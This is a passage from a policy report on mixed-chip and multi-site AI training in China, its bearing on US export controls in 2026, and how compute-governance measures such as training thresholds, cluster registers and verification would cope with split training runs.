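Faster links could make much larger multi-site runs possible, as in Epoch AI's hypothetical design for an American run. Its 23 sites would use 10 gigawatts of power in total and be connected by 4,800 km of fibre. They would train a model with 72 trillion parameters for 100 days, using 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times the training compute of Grok 4. The sites would exchange gradients at every step, about every five seconds, over links of 6 petabits per second, nearly 1,900 times the speed of China Telecom's.

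The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and the exchanges would add at most five days. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses until they can't get enough power in one place, because several sites mean more permits, more points of failure and more complicated software.

### How far training over the internet could grow

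Epoch AI is optimistic about the engineering of training over ordinary internet connections, but doubts that the groups doing it can collect enough chips. The largest runs of this kind have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, four times as fast as frontier training. At the end of 2025 they were about 1,000 times smaller than the largest conventional runs. If both trends held, they would catch up in about five and a half years.

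Epoch AI used two older networks to judge whether this growth can last. Folding@home, which simulated proteins on volunteers' computers, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, enough for about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money could pay for an AI site capable of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concludes from these comparisons that today's networks could grow 30 to 3,000-fold but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

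This ceiling applies less directly to China's clusters. Their owners don't need to recruit thousands of volunteers, and a few organisations already control tens of thousands of chips each. But unlike a volunteer with one idle computer, the owners would have to agree to set aside their own work for months at a time. There is also no Chinese growth rate to compare with Epoch AI's figure of 20-fold a year, because Di-PS is the only published run across several Chinese clusters that produced a finished model and whose training compute is known.

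## What mixed and distributed computing means for export controls

Chinese developers are short of computing power partly because of US export controls, which aim to keep advanced chips, and the means of making them, out of China. Beijing also limits purchases of foreign chips. Mixed-chip and multi-site training don't break any of these rules when the chips are already in China, but they could make the rules less effective by letting developers do more with the chips they have.

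### The US rules in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, grades chips by total processing performance (TPP). This is roughly a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800 and Huawei's Ascend 910C about 12,000. Since October 2023, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more has needed a licence for export to China, and the limit is lower for chips with high performance for their area.

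In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for the H200, which matches the H100's TPP but has more memory. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The exporter must show that US customers won't face delays, and shipments to China can't exceed half of what US customers have received. An independent American laboratory must also test samples. The US government approved ten Chinese buyers, but AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia has since stopped shipping, without giving a reason. The company sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter to 25 October.

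Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain banned, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The weaker H20 has needed a licence since April 2025. It is slow enough for the January rule, but the rule also requires a chip to be on sale in the United States and ties exports to American sales. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, so the chip probably doesn't qualify.

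Other rules make it harder for China to produce its own chips by restricting chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside an accelerator's processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) brought this memory under control in December 2024. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a note by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, adds that American suppliers may still send limited exports to less advanced Chinese factories.

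Chinese companies could also design a chip and have a foreign foundry (a contract chip factory) make it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added checks for foundries and for the firms that package and test chips. In November 2026, BIS removed two ways for these firms to show that a Chinese-designed chip was not a restricted data-centre chip, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

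### Renting chips abroad

The same November rule restricts renting. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that this limit equals 758 H100s or H200s, or five racks of Nvidia's GB200. If a data centre won't identify its customers' owners, the supplier must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping.

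The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users, are exempt. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to that list. Data centres inside the United States appear to fall outside the new control because their chips have not been exported.

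The rule's legal basis is disputed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, and notes that the agency had supported a bill that would have extended its powers. BIS now says that an existing rule has prohibited some of this business since 2023. A successful legal challenge could therefore reopen the leasing route.

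### China's own limits

Beijing has also held back imports. About 600,000 H200s were stored in Hong Kong in November, awaiting approval to enter the mainland, according to two anonymous sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. CNA cites an earlier report that fewer than 200,000 in total would probably be approved. Officials reportedly wanted companies to use the H200s for training and Chinese chips for serving models.

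The stockpile figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. Judging by CNA's figures, an eight-chip H200 server cost about $300,000 in late 2025, or $37,500 per chip. At that price, 600,000 chips would be worth $22.5 billion, while $2.4 billion would buy only about 64,000. Nvidia may have sold some of the chips in other quarters or not yet counted them as revenue, but the stockpile figure needs better evidence.

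If it is right, Beijing is holding back stored chips with the same combined peak rate as about 790,000 Ascend 910C cards, which is close to the number of accelerators of all types that Huawei shipped in China in 2025. For now, China's own policy may therefore restrict supply as much as the American limit on the H200 does.

### How the two methods could weaken the rules

American performance limits apply to individual chips, but a training run depends on the combined computing power of all its chips. A developer who can combine different chips can add older, weaker or leftover ones to a run, and China has plenty of these. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, the Washington think tank CSIS counted 790,000 A800s and H800s, two weakened Nvidia chips sold before a 2023 ban. It also projected deliveries of 1.9 million H20s and B20s over 2024 and 2025.

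Not all of these chips are equally useful in a mixed run. In April, FlagCX, the Beijing academy's communication library, still couldn't run an AllReduce that combined Huawei chips with other makers' chips. That left pipeline methods like H2's, or Di-PS, where each cluster uses one type of chip. The newest permitted Nvidia card, the RTX PRO 5500, is a workstation product that Nvidia did not design for large clusters. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent want it mainly for serving models, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. It could still help training indirectly by freeing better chips from serving models.

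Joining sites means a developer no longer needs to buy tens of thousands of matching chips at once or find enough electricity for them in one place. The smallest cluster in the Di-PS run had only 448 chips. A smuggled shipment of that size would be too small to train a large model alone, but it could add to a run across many sites. Enforcement that relies on spotting unusually large orders would then miss a larger share of the chips used to train large models. Splitting the power supply across sites matters less for export controls, which don't limit China's electricity, but it affects how easily outsiders could detect a run.

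BIS anticipated part of this problem in its rule on rented chips, which applies the 12 million TPP limit to the total across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that these are facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and that a digital link is enough to qualify. An operator therefore can't stay under the limit by dividing one service among several buildings.

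It is less clear whether the definition covers a customer who rents from several unrelated operators and joins their chips with its own software. With a method like Di-PS, the clusters might exchange data only every two hours, and the operators themselves might not share anything. The amounts involved are significant. In 100 days at 40% utilisation, 757 H100s, the most that the limit allows, could do

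757 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is almost twice the training compute of the Di-PS run. Ignoring any loss from splitting the run, four such data centres could match LongCat-2.0, but matching Grok 4 would take almost 200. The loophole, if it exists, would help a developer train a respectable model but would be a very awkward way to reach the frontier. A data centre whose main user is Chinese could also fall under the older 2023 control, which has no such allowance.

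### What better use of chips is worth

Both methods get more work out of existing chips but don't produce any new ones. A developer's useful computing is

number of chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

so raising utilisation by half is worth as much as having half as many chips again. The table applies this to a hypothetical stock of Ascend 910C cards, using the peak of 752 trillion operations per second that Blablová and Rahman give:

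| Cards | Utilisation | Useful computing in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 1 million | 30% | 7.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 1 million | 40% | 9.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 2 million | 20% | 9.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 2 million | 30% | 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

Doubling utilisation from 20% to 40% would be as good as doubling the chip supply, but a developer can do it only once, because few large runs anywhere get much above 40%. A growing industry can double its chip supply repeatedly. The gain in utilisation would also have to come mostly from better software inside each cluster, because mixing chips and joining sites usually lower utilisation slightly.

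Mixed-chip and multi-site computing mainly help by putting idle chips to work. If 30% of a country's chips are idle because their clusters are too small or too mismatched to be useful, and pooling runs those chips at 90% of their normal output, total output rises by 39%. China's idle share is unknown, and ordinary job scheduling could achieve much of the same gain without multi-site training.

Joining clusters can, however, increase the computing power available for one laboratory's largest run. The fastest of the nine Di-PS clusters had only 15% of their combined peak, so joining them made nearly seven times as much computing power available for one model. Epoch AI estimates a penalty factor of 1.5 for training in separate groups, which reduces the gain to about 4.5 times. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so this one-off gain equals about 11 months of that growth.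 Doubling utilisation equals about five months. Neither would close a gap of several years, but both could matter to a laboratory that is only a little behind.

### How many chips China can get

Estimates of future supply mix targets, orders and actual deliveries:

| Source | Number of chips | What the number means |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | About 750,000 | Huawei's production target for 2026 |
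| H200, approved imports | Tens of thousands to under 200,000 | Known deliveries, and the reported upper limit on approvals |
| H200 in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | Anonymous estimate of chips awaiting Beijing's approval |
| RTX PRO 5500 | 300,000 to 600,000 | 5–10% of more than 6 million ordered from China |

The last row assumes that Nvidia fills the same small share of all Chinese orders that one source mentioned to Reuters. These cards will add little in 2026 because commercial deliveries start in early 2027, according to NDTV Profit's *Banned From Top AI Chips, Chinese Giants Just Dropped $35 Billion*.

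Even figures for past production vary widely. Blablová and Rahman report that Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024 and aimed for 400,000 chips of the 910 series in 2025. CSIS projected 1.9 million 910Bs and 910Cs for the same two years, about three times as many. Part of the gap may come from counting dies in one case and cards in the other. CSIS expects China to keep its manufacturing capacity and yields secret, so better estimates may be slow to appear.

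Most of Huawei's chips come from SMIC, China's leading foundry. SMIC's yield, the share of chips that work, was reportedly below 50% on its 7-nanometre process, compared with 90% at the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. Raising a foundry's yield from 45% to 90% would double its supply of working chips without any new equipment, which is more than pooling chips could plausibly add.

SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on wafers and come almost entirely from the Dutch company ASML. SMIC instead makes 7-nanometre chips by exposing each layer several times with older machines, which is slower and leaves more room for error. CSIS cites an allegation that Huawei was testing a machine of the advanced type, with mass production planned for 2027.

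A shortage of high-bandwidth memory could limit accelerator production even if SMIC's manufacturing improves. Accelerators without this memory are of little use for large models, and pooling chips through software can't make up for memory that hasn't been produced. Blablová and Rahman identify export controls on this memory as an obstacle to the next generation of Chinese chips.

Some of Huawei's earlier supply also came from abroad. TSMC made an estimated two million or more Ascend 910B dies for companies that were fronts for Huawei. Each 910C card uses two dies, so that is enough for a million cards, the number in the first row of the utilisation table. This one enforcement failure therefore added more computing power than China could gain from any realistic improvement in pooling, which helps explain why the newer rules focus on who designed a chip.

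### Leasing and smuggling

Rented and smuggled chips have probably mattered more to Chinese developers than either mixed-chip or multi-site training. By the estimate cited at the start, rented chips supply nearly a quarter of China's AI computing and smuggled chips about a fifth. If the rented share disappeared, the remaining chips would have to do about a third more work, and if both disappeared, about 80% more. Under favourable assumptions, pooling might make up for the loss of rented chips, but it is unlikely to make up for the loss of both.

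The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Licensed sales of Hopper chips to China, at $2.4 billion a quarter, would total less than $10 billion a year. The forecast suggests that leasing was a much larger route than licensed sales, though it may also include sales lost to the new licensing requirements. Nvidia expects no fall in total revenue because other customers are waiting for its chips. China's Ministry of Commerce has promised unspecified countermeasures.

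Smuggling is harder to measure. Blablová and Rahman thought in 2025 that tens of thousands of high-performance chips had probably been smuggled into China. NDTV Profit also reports that a contractor for the server maker Super Micro pleaded guilty in a diversion case worth $2.5 billion. At last year's server price, that sum would buy about 67,000 H200s, although the case may have involved other hardware and some of it may not have reached China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that American lawmakers are also asking whether officials mishandled an investigation into diverted chips.

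Smugglers charge heavily for the risk. By the end of October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. A server with the newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Mixed and multi-site training would make small, irregular shipments more useful, so the new limits on leasing could make these training methods and smuggling more attractive in combination.

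### Do the controls work?

Critics of the controls argue that they are unreliable and encourage China to develop substitutes. The policy has been inconsistent. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the system. BIS formally withdrew it only in November 2026. The H200 went from banned to permitted within three years, but Nvidia then stopped selling it. A Chinese company that plans several years ahead has good reason to prefer a domestic supplier, even an inferior one.

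Nvidia makes this argument too. A spokesperson told Reuters that Chinese makers of workstation chips had seen "unprecedented growth since 2022", when the controls began. Nvidia loses sales because of the controls, so it isn't neutral, but the market has shifted. The company once had about 90% of China's AI chip market, and its then chief executive said its share of the data-centre chip market had fallen to effectively nothing.

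Supporters of the controls can reply that China was already trying to replace foreign chips. Its 2017 national AI plan identified hardware as a weakness, and the government has since given domestic manufacturers large subsidies. Beijing's reluctance to allow H200 imports also suggests that freer American sales would not stop the effort. This argument is only partly convincing, because Beijing limits imports in part because it fears being cut off again, and the controls created much of that fear.

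The case for the controls rests on the size of the gap between American and Chinese computing power. CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million accelerators at the end of 2025 and China would have 4.6 million. China's accelerators were also weaker on average. Blablová and Rahman expected China to stay at least one hardware generation behind, and at a substantial disadvantage for the rest of the decade, unless the controls eroded or China solved several technical problems very quickly. They found that more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 had been trained on Western hardware.

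Some of that evidence is out of date. As of July 2025, Huawei's published training runs had used only a few thousand Ascend chips, but Meituan has since trained LongCat-2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Meituan's run was still about 50 times smaller than Grok 4's, so it is stronger evidence that China can train large models on its own chips than that the gap is closing.

CSIS argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in at least one laboratory. By that standard, joining sites threatens the controls more than one would expect from the national totals, because it concentrates computing power without moving any hardware. CSIS noted reports of distributed training in China but thought the approach would need breakthroughs in asynchronous methods. Di-PS has since provided a working asynchronous method for a 100-billion-parameter model.

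CSIS nevertheless expects a patchwork of smuggled, weakened and domestic chips to fail once a single frontier model needs millions of them. This seems right if training runs keep growing at anything like their recent rate. Linking sites can pool their computing power, but somebody still has to make or buy all the chips. If progress came to depend more on better algorithms than on larger runs, the number of chips and the controls on them would matter less.

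### What would settle the dispute

The premium for smuggled H200 servers rose sharply in the year to October 2026, which suggests that demand was still outpacing the supply of available substitutes. If Chinese chips and better pooling were replacing American hardware, the premium should have shrunk. The price also reflects Beijing's import limits, so it measures the total shortage rather than the effect of American policy alone.

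Developers' choices would be better evidence. If companies that can get Nvidia chips start to train their largest models on Chinese ones, the substitutes have become competitive. So far, the orders for millions of RTX PRO 5500s and DeepSeek's reported use of Nvidia hardware for V4 suggest that they haven't. If Chinese laboratories lose rented chips at the leasing deadline in February 2027 but continue to release larger models on schedule, the controls have less effect than their supporters believe. Delays, smaller models or rationed services would suggest that the supporters are right, provided that Beijing doesn't change its import policy at the same time.

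A published training run well above 10²⁵ FLOP, spread across several Chinese sites or several makers' chips, would be evidence that pooling can overcome fragmented supply. Independent counts of the working chips SMIC produces and of China's stocks of high-bandwidth memory would show whether there is enough new hardware for such runs to keep growing.

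## What it means for compute governance

Compute governance is the use of chips and computing to observe, limit or verify AI development. It includes export controls, safety laws that apply above a certain amount of training compute, registers of large clusters, and inspections to verify an agreement between countries. Many of these measures are based on the assumption that training a powerful model takes a large site that is hard to hide. Di-PS is a useful test of that assumption because none of its nine clusters had more than 2,176 chips.

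### Why regulate chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives four reasons why governments can use computing power to govern AI. Large-scale training takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical goods, so a government can deny people access to them, which is much harder with data or algorithms. Computing power is easy to measure and report. A few companies dominate key steps in chip production, such as design and fabrication.

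Regulators also need training compute to be a rough guide to what a model can do, and it becomes a less reliable guide as training methods improve. LongCat-2.0, for example, was much closer to the frontier in test scores than in training compute. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses an estimate that training algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁵ FLOP to train would take about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP three years later, roughly a quarter of the compute used in the Di-PS run.

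According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Multi-site training could remove the need for large clusters, and better algorithms could make smaller models dangerous.

Governments would find some multi-site runs much harder to stop than others. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* reserves "decentralised" for runs in which many people contribute chips and no central body is in charge. There might be no single way to shut down such a run. The Chinese runs described so far all had an organisation in charge, and Di-PS also depended on a central parameter server. Shutting down that server would have stopped the clusters from combining their work.

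### Thresholds for total training compute

Several laws and proposals set a threshold in FLOP. The table uses Rahman's summary of them and compares each with the two finished Chinese runs:

| Rule | Threshold | What it requires | Di-PS | LongCat-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Safety evaluations and attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour | 14% of the threshold | About at the threshold |
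| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency and incident reports, with penalties of up to $1 million | 1.4% | 10% |
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Reports to the government | 1.4% | 10% |
| International agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues in 2025 | 10²⁴ FLOP | A ban on larger training runs | 1.4 times the threshold | 10 times |

None of these rules governs training in China today, so the comparison only shows how each would treat runs of this size.

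Splitting a run between sites doesn't take it below a FLOP threshold, because the rules count all the operations used to train the model. Di-PS was below the EU threshold only because it was a fairly small run. LongCat-2.0 is borderline only because reports differ on how much text it was trained on.

These rules are slightly stricter for split runs, which need more computation to produce an equally good model. If the penalty for nine clusters is a factor of 1.5, as Epoch AI's estimate suggests, a split run of 10²⁵ FLOP produces a model about as good as one from a single-site run of 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

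However, a threshold only determines who has to report. The developer knows the number of parameters and training tokens, but a regulator usually has to ask for them. When all the chips are at one large site, the regulator can at least check the answer against the site's power use and chip count. Splitting a run across many small sites makes that check much harder, so the rule depends more on honest reporting, insiders or inspections.

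### Registers of large clusters

Executive Order 14110 also covered clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule added a second condition, that the cluster's internal links run at over 300 Gbps. The largest Di-PS site peaked at 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about a 200th of the order's threshold.

Counting the nine sites as one cluster would not have brought them under the rule, since their combined peak was only 3.3 × 10¹⁸. The rule would also have missed Meituan's cluster, at roughly 1.8 to 3.5 × 10¹⁹, and probably Sugon 8000, at about 4.9 × 10¹⁹. For Chinese clusters, the high threshold was therefore a bigger problem than the possibility of splitting a run across sites.

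Scher and colleagues proposed a far lower threshold, the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s. Each of the nine Di-PS sites had a peak speed equivalent to about 230 to 480 H100s. A register with this threshold would therefore have listed all of them, although it wouldn't necessarily have shown that they were training one model.

Together, the sites were equivalent to about 3,300 H100s. A rule that adds up linked sites would therefore have made a difference to this run only if its threshold were between about 480 and 3,300 H100s. With a lower threshold, at least one site would have had to register anyway, and with a higher one, none would have had to.

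### Power use and satellite images

A frontier-scale data centre is too large and uses too much power to hide, as Rahman points out, so outsiders can track it through satellite images and electricity grid data. The Di-PS sites were much smaller. If each accelerator used about one kilowatt, roughly what Sugon 8000's heat output implies, the largest site would have used about 2 megawatts and all nine together about 10 megawatts. A 2-megawatt site is hard to tell from an ordinary data centre or a factory.

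Larger sites may also be possible to conceal. CSIS suggests that China could place big clusters at aluminium smelters or in industrial parks near hydroelectric dams, where heavy power use is normal, but it doesn't identify any such site.

Hiding a frontier-scale run would be much harder than hiding Di-PS. The earlier estimate for matching Grok 4 in 100 days used 500,000 Ascend 910C cards. If these were split across ten sites, each site would use about 50 megawatts at the same power per card. Keeping every site no larger than the biggest Di-PS cluster would take about 230 sites, and training across that many would probably waste a lot more computation.

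### Traffic between the sites

Di-PS produced regular traffic. If each parameter took two bytes, every cluster sent 200 GB and received 200 GB about every two hours, or 4.8 TB a day in total. For nine clusters, that is 43 TB a day, all to or from the same 16 servers. Li and colleagues recorded bursts of up to 16.4 Gbps at one of these servers.

Someone who already suspected particular sites could use such a pattern as supporting evidence. Finding unknown sites by searching all internet traffic is much harder. Most traffic is encrypted, so an observer sees only its volume, timing and route, and an operator can disguise these. Rahman rates this kind of monitoring as very ineffective but calls for more research on whether any detection method is feasible. *The Closing Window* lists it as a possible response that competent adversaries might defeat. Neither source reports a test of it on a real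 training run.

Larger runs may leave more obvious traces. The ten-site example needed links of hundreds of gigabits to several terabits per second, though compression could reduce this. A developer would have to lease or build those links, and the contracts and equipment orders might be easier to find than the traffic itself.

### What a cloud company can report

Governments could require cloud companies to report customers who rent enough chips to train a large model. A developer could avoid this by renting from several companies and keeping each rental below the reporting threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this practice, called compute structuring, with splitting up bank transactions to evade money-laundering rules.

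If nine companies had each hosted an equal share of Di-PS, each would have seen about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. They could have recognised the work as a single run only by combining their records. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* likewise considers detection difficult unless providers share information. In 2025, it judged that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was progressing too slowly. Sharing information would require competitors to disclose details about their customers.

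A cloud company that supplied just one of the clusters might still have noticed the job. Li and colleagues say that every cluster was allocated exclusively to it, so a provider would have seen one customer occupy an entire cluster, often of more than 1,000 chips, for up to a month. But they also describe themselves as one of the largest providers of model training, which suggests they controlled the clusters. A rule for cloud companies wouldn't cover a developer that uses its own chips.

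### Checks inside the chips

A chip could help prove its location by answering coded messages from servers at known places. Because signals can't travel faster than light, the response time limits how far away the chip can be. If the round trip takes 10 ms over optical fibre, the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. Comparing response times from several servers narrows down the area.

Another proposal, offline licensing, would make chips stop working unless the authorities regularly renewed their licences. A related mechanism would allow fast communication only within approved groups of chips. Rahman says this would block the exchanges that multi-site training needs. But unless the restriction also covered slow connections, it seems unlikely to block them in a system like Di-PS, which exchanged parameters over fairly slow links through ordinary servers.

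Current chips don't have these mechanisms, and many can't have them added later. Huawei would have to build them into its own chips, which it has no reason to do for an American regulator. Location checks would be most useful for finding smuggled foreign chips. In the case of Di-PS, they would have shown that there were chips at nine sites, but not that those chips were training the same model.

Workload verification is meant to establish what the chips are computing. This could have worked fairly well on Di-PS because each cluster held a complete copy of the model. An inspector with access to one cluster could have learned that the model had 100 billion parameters, but not how much text the other eight clusters had processed. The parameter server's records could have given the total training compute, because the server weighted each cluster's changes by the number of tokens processed. However,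 it ran on ordinary machines that a register of AI chips would not list.

### The United States watching China

The US government can learn about Chinese clusters from export records, satellites, intelligence and published research. Export records don't cover chips made in China. According to the shipment figures cited at the start, Nvidia and AMD supplied about 59% of the accelerators shipped in China in 2025, so any system based on American sales would already miss roughly 40%. The missing share will grow if Huawei and other Chinese suppliers expand as planned.

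Production estimates can partly fill the gap, but those for Huawei differ by a factor of about three. CSIS expects that the United States might not discover major Chinese advances until one or two years after they happen. The public record of Di-PS exists only because its developers chose to publish a conference paper.

### China regulating its own developers

Beijing is in a much better position to monitor AI computing. It can ask Huawei and SMIC how many chips they make, and state-owned telecom companies run the country's main long-distance networks. The national monitoring and scheduling platform coordinates the supply of computing and is not a safety register. But the government has already connected to most of the country's AI computing resources, and could presumably ask their operators what they are training.

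Multi-site training therefore takes little power away from the Chinese state. Smuggled chips are a more serious gap in its oversight, since their owners have reason to hide them from both Chinese and American officials. Beijing's priorities may also matter more than its ability to monitor. It encourages developers to pool scattered computing power, and a military university helped develop Di-PS.

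### Two states verifying an agreement

An agreement between the United States and China would be harder to verify than a domestic law, because a government that wants to cheat can alter its records and protect the people involved. Rahman rates the main ways to detect hidden multi-site training:

| Measure | Effectiveness against non-state groups | Effectiveness against a state | Burden on others |
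|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Rahman recommends the first four. His ratings are judgements rather than test results, but the general pattern is convincing. No single measure is highly effective against a state, so an agreement would need several.

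Inspections have a precedent in nuclear arms control. Rahman notes that the United States and Russia carried out 18 a year at each other's nuclear facilities between 2011 and 2022. That many inspections would cover each of the nine Di-PS sites twice a year, but only about 8% of the sites in a 230-site run. Inspectors wouldn't need to visit every site, since evidence from one could lead them to others. But they would have to visit several at once, because an asynchronous run can continue after losing a cluster.

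### How serious the problem is

Rahman concludes from a simulation that a determined developer could exceed every current or proposed compute threshold using clusters too small to require registration, though costs would rise steeply with scale. He acknowledges that the simulation relies on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 groups. It extends those results to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times more groups. He says the exact figures above 10²⁶ FLOP are especially uncertain.

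Di-PS partly supports this. Rahman cites Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet using 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, as the largest published run of the DiLoCo type. Di-PS used about three times as much compute, so the method has worked beyond that scale. But even its smallest site was more than 14 times the proposed registration threshold. No published run has trained a very large model on hundreds or thousands of tiny clusters, which is the case that would worry a regulator most.

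There are also good reasons to think compute governance can survive multi-site training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* points out that the new methods change how developers use chips but not how many they need. Splitting a run requires more chips, and a count of chips made and sold includes them wherever they are installed. A regulator with good production records would notice if the 500,000 cards in the earlier example disappeared.

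Mixing chips weakens this argument because a developer can add old, unregistered chips to new, registered ones. A register that listed only new chips would leave out the A800s and H800s that China received before the 2023 ban. Owners would have to declare their existing chips too, and a regulator would struggle to prove that the declarations were complete.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that outsiders' ability to detect frontier training runs could weaken within a decade if multi-site training continues to scale. Large buildings and heavy power use are already unreliable signs of a training run at around 10²⁴ FLOP. They are still useful at frontier scale, because even a divided run would need several large sites or an enormous number of small ones.

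### Adding up linked sites

Regulators could apply cluster thresholds to all linked sites together, as the November 2026 US rule on rented chips already does for "linked data centers". But deciding which links count is difficult. If any digital connection is enough, much of the capacity in China could be counted as one enormous cluster because it belongs to a national computing network, even though most of the network's jobs are small and run at a single site. If only very fast links count, the threshold would not cover Di-PS.

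A better definition would cover all sites that contribute updates to the same model, however often the sites exchange them. It covers both two-stage optimisation and synchronous training. The drawback is that a regulator has to know what the sites are computing, so the definition works best with developer reports, server records and inspections.

### Smaller reporting units and memory limits

The proposed threshold of 16 H100s equals two ordinary eight-chip servers. It is more than 6,000 times lower than the old American threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, so a register would have to include many universities and smaller companies. *The Closing Window* recognises that lower thresholds make tracking harder and more intrusive. A regulator that collects thousands of small declarations may also have less time to check the few important ones.

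Rahman suggests adding a memory threshold of 1,280 GB, the amount in 16 H100s. In the usual form of two-stage optimisation, each site has to hold the whole model, and by the rule of thumb given at the start, the working data for training a 100-billion-parameter model takes up 0.8 to 2 TB. Rahman estimates that the threshold would force an evader to use about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run by about half.

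He considers the burden on others small because ordinary research machines would fall below the limit, but that may soon change. His own hardware figures give 192 GB per chip for Nvidia's GB200 rack, so seven of those chips would exceed the limit. Regulators would have to raise the threshold as memory grows, which would also allow larger unregistered models.

### Chip registers and whistleblowers

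A chip register would record who owns each accelerator and when it is sold or scrapped. This is probably the most useful response to multi-site training because it doesn't depend on where the chips are or how they connect. It would need manufacturers to cooperate. An American register could cover Nvidia, but only China could make Huawei take part, and a joint register would require each country to trust the other's factory records.

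Rewards for whistleblowers could start sooner, since they need no new hardware. A training run across many sites needs more people to buy, install and repair equipment, and any of them could report it. According to Rahman, the US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report violations of chip export rules. He proposes a similar programme for unauthorised training runs. Rewards would help less against a secret government project in another country, where insiders would take a much greater risk.

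Some countries may also object that tighter controls keep them dependent on foreign companies. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Pakistan warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). A shared register would be easier to defend if it measured everyone's chips without restricting who may buy them.

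### What the US–China dialogue has said about compute

The published statements from the US–China AI dialogue do not cover counting chips, registering clusters or limiting training compute. Chips come up mainly as a trade dispute. In the first round of talks, in 2024, the American side wanted to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side wanted the export controls lifted, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). When the two countries agreed in May 2026 to resume talks, their leaders avoided discussing chip controls at the summit, according to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026).

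In September the US and China set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of the agreement, and neither mentions computing power. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were still among Xi Jinping's main requests that week. She also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the Security Council for systems that would let governments verify each other's commitments. His request went further than the incident channel.

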